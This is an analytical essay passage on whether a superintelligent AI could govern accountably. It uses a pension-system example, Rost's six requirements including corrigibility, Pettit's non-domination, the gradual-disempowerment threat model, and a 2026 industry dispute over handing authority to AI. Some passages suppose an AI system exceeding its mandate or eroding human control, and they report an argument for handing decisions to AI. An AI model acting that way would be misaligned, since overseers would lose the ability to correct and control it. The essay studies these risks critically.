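A country can usually survive the failure of one check on its officials because others remain. Rost illustrates this with central banks, using the political scientist Mark Bovens's division of accountability into three parts: transparency, which lets overseers see what an institution does and why; answerability, which lets them make it justify itself; and sanctionability, which lets them impose consequences. If a central bank publishes little, legislators who employ their own economists may still ask it hard questions, and politicians can still replace its governor.

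Suppose each of the three checks misses a bad decision 30% of the time. All three will miss the same decision 2.7% of the time if they fail independently, but 30% of the time if they always fail together. Rost gives no such numbers, but argues that the checks would fail together if a superintelligent system held power, because all three depend on overseers being able to evaluate what it does. Overseers who could not follow its reasoning would gain little from reading it or questioning the system about it, and would not know when to impose a penalty.

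This is less true of a system that only advises. Parliament can sack the minister or switch off the pension system without understanding it, and Rost agrees that sanctions are the easiest of the three to preserve. Parliament can also see from the poverty figures when something is going wrong, but it has no comparable measure of fairness, so on fairness the three checks would probably fail together.

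Accountability is one of six requirements that Rost applies to an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate. The table gives the outlook for meeting each.

| Requirement | What it demands | Rost's view |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest decisions | Needs new political theory |
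| Accountability | Overseers can see, question and punish | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Subsidiarity | Power stays at the lowest level that can use it well | Better institutions could repair it |
| Resilience | Government keeps working if the system fails | Better institutions could repair it |

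For resilience, Rost suggests using several systems that check one another. For subsidiarity, the law could limit the system's mandate and have an independent body enforce the limits. These limits would be under constant pressure. After some good years, parliament might let the pension system set disability benefits too. In a banking crisis, ministers might let it exceed its mandate and legalise this afterwards. Since retirement ages affect hospitals and schools, nobody could say exactly where pension policy ended.

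Rost's own European example suggests that such limits are hard to enforce. National parliaments can object when they think a proposed European Union law takes over matters that countries should settle themselves. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a proposal, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it withdrew the proposal for lack of political support, and it could have proceeded despite the objections.

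One could object that Rost takes all six requirements from theories that value democratic control, so a system that nobody can understand was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same requirements. Those results show that the test can distinguish between institutions, but they would not persuade an instrumentalist who rejects the requirements.

The evidence from systems already in use is suggestive at most. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI, from American sentencing tools to the voluntary promises of leading AI companies. Legitimacy and non-domination showed strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience did, even for a tool as simple as COMPAS. But Rost was the only rater. The most capable systems also had the weakest rules, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether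 capability or weak rules caused the strain.

### Why a benevolent adviser may still dominate

The idea of non-domination comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that a person is free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in her life, whether or not anyone uses it. A kind master may never give his slave a harsh order, but the slave still has to keep him in a good mood and lives well only as long as the master is willing.

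Suppose that the pension system only ever recommends schedules that tram drivers would accept if they could understand them, and that the ministry always adopts its recommendations. The drivers are still like the slave in that they could do little to stop a bad schedule. They might even change their behaviour to try to get better recommendations. If a rumour spread that the system favoured occupations whose members often appeal, their union might file hundreds of pointless appeals every year in case it was true.

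The minister could reply that the adviser has no power over anyone, since she can refuse its advice and parliament can get rid of it. These powers offer some protection, but Pettit wants citizens to have an equal share of control over those in power, and they give citizens only a crude form of it. An employee who can resign but never complain has similarly crude control over her boss. Parliament has somewhat more control than that employee because it can also make rules about anything it can see in the schedule, such as a difference between two kinds of driver.

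It is also doubtful that software can dominate anybody. A flood may ruin a farmer, but it does not dominate him, because it has no will. If the pension system is a tool without aims, the tram drivers' complaint is about the people who choose its settings. A minister who can run the system 20 times and pick the result she likes has the kind of uncontrolled power that Pettit objects to.

Rost has in mind a more capable system that does act on its own. The usual republican remedies, narrowing an institution's mandate or replacing its officials, would achieve little if its power came from being far more able than everyone meant to control it.

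### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a society could lose control of its institutions without a coup or a machine rebellion. In their account, two things keep governments, economies and cultures roughly in line with what people want. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, so they have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

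Citizens have less deliberate control over government when its decisions lack public reasons. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Elections would continue, but citizens would find it harder to understand or criticise what the government did.

Some writers think the control citizens have because the state needs them matters more than their formal control, though people rarely notice it. States that live on oil revenue suggest what happens without it. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers, and used AI systems as officials and police, might need its citizens even less.

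In 1994, the pension ministry could have made tram drivers work longer because they seldom appealed, but several officials would have had to know the reason and keep quiet. Any of them might have refused or told a journalist. An AI system that nobody understands can have the same effect without anyone knowing the reason, so no official would know to object.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition pushes institutions down this path, since companies and countries that insist on human decisions fall behind those that don't. Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, for instance, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as requiring AI systems to produce work people can understand, but they admit that nobody has a plausible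 plan for stopping the process.

The main criticism is that this argument explains how most people might lose power but not how everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still own the capital and hold the highest offices. If AI systems did what these people wanted and told them the truth, the few dozen people who run the most powerful states and AI companies would see the danger and could agree to avoid it. The convincing versions of this argument therefore either assume that AI systems do not reliably do what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power.

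This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but a tram driver would still lose her say over her retirement, whether power passed to a machine or to a few dozen people who own machines.

A sociological criticism is more encouraging for her. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who organise, resist and change course. But people can only resist what they notice. Tram drivers know when they retire and can strike over it. If a system made hospital waits slightly longer for people who seldom complain, probably nobody would organise against it.

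### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

In late November 2026, the companies building the most capable AI systems quarreled publicly over this subject. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more intelligent than people. She described an instrumentalist argument that if AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters, keeping it from deciding would be irrational or even unethical. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases, though he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that led to worse ones.

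Rival executives took the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

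Anthropic told Axios that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as designing a drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its report.

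Outside critics were dissatisfied with both sides. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's earlier writing that he supported a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought that most AI companies knew a handover was unpopular but had no better plan for a world with superintelligence.

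Both companies say publicly that people should stay in charge, but neither statement settles what the pensions ministry may do. The system's task is to design a schedule, which the minister then adopts as an act of government. If she signs a schedule she cannot evaluate, the system has in practice settled the law by completing its task. The tram drivers would be no better off, even though she could truthfully say that a human had made the decision.

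### Whether there was much public reasoning to lose

Defenders of AI advice can fairly ask how much public reasoning there was before AI, since most voters do not follow most policy. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that President Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey's beach towns in 1916 because of shark attacks. Other researchers dispute this finding, but few would claim that voters are good at telling bad decisions from bad luck, even when governments explain themselves.

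A public reason can be useful even if nearly everyone ignores it. A researcher at the tram drivers' union who finds a mistake in the ministry's injury figures can tell a journalist, who can ask the minister about it on television. If the ministry then corrects the mistake, millions of people who never looked at the figures benefit. When nobody can understand the reasons for a schedule, the few people who would have checked them can't.

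AI could also improve public reasoning. A tram driver who never understood the old pension law can ask an assistant to explain it in her own language. The law has reasons behind it, so the explanation can be true. If AI systems did this for a thousand ordinary laws, citizens might gain more understanding than they lost through one incomprehensible schedule. But the schedule would still bind the tram drivers, and understanding other laws would not help them contest it.

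AI can also help people reason with one another. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and his colleagues published a study of the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the philosopher. Members of small groups each wrote their opinion on a political issue. The system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, the members criticised them, and it revised them. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

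Researchers have since turned to much larger groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) sets out what software would need to do for tens of thousands of people to deliberate online. It has to collect their ideas, find out what others think of them, and show everyone where the discussion stands. If participants submit 3,000 ideas, nobody can read them all, so the software must select which ideas each person sees. If it rarely showed the tram drivers' proposal, few people would know the proposal existed. Grossi finds almost no research on which algorithms such platforms should use.

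Even so, this is a much safer use of AI than the pension schedule. The mediator works with reasons that people have given, and they can read and reject the statement it produces. A ministry could use one to help citizens agree on the aims of a pension reform, but that would not explain why tram drivers in particular should work longer.

### Whether citizens' own AI advisers would help

Citizens might use their own AI advisers to question the ministry's. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that many problems of oversight would disappear if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues list such systems among their possible remedies. In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that AI powerful enough to make important decisions is also powerful enough to scrutinise them. Danaher doubted this a decade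 ago, partly because citizens would depend on whoever built their assistants.

Advisers would clearly help when they found something that people could check for themselves. Suppose the union's adviser searches the injury data and reports that one large tram depot recorded no injuries for three years because it never sent in its forms. A journalist can ring the depot and ask, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can follow how the adviser found this. The opposition and the union's lawyers would then have an argument again.

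Suppose instead that the adviser reports that, all things considered, the two extra years are unjustified, and that no faithful explanation is short enough for a person to follow. The ministry's system disagrees. The tram driver now has two systems she cannot understand and must choose between them by their records or by who made them. Parliament can at least use the disagreement to decide what to examine. Agreement between the systems would reassure her only if they were unlikely to make the same mistakes, and two products of the same company, trained on much the same data, might well do so.

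A citizen may also stop checking her own AI adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. Tests showing that no single answer can do much harm therefore miss part of the danger. A tram driver whose adviser has been right about her taxes for six years may well follow its advice on a pensions vote without asking why. She would then be relying on its record, just as the minister relies on the record of the system that advises on pensions.

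Perfectly loyal and accurate advisers would create a different problem. Each of the 40 occupations would have one, and each adviser would presumably find excellent arguments for letting its own members retire earlier. Somebody would still have to decide among them, and the losers would want a reason. If the advisers instead reached a bargain too complicated for any of their members to follow, the tram driver might have to work the same two extra years, and her own adviser would be unable to tell her why.
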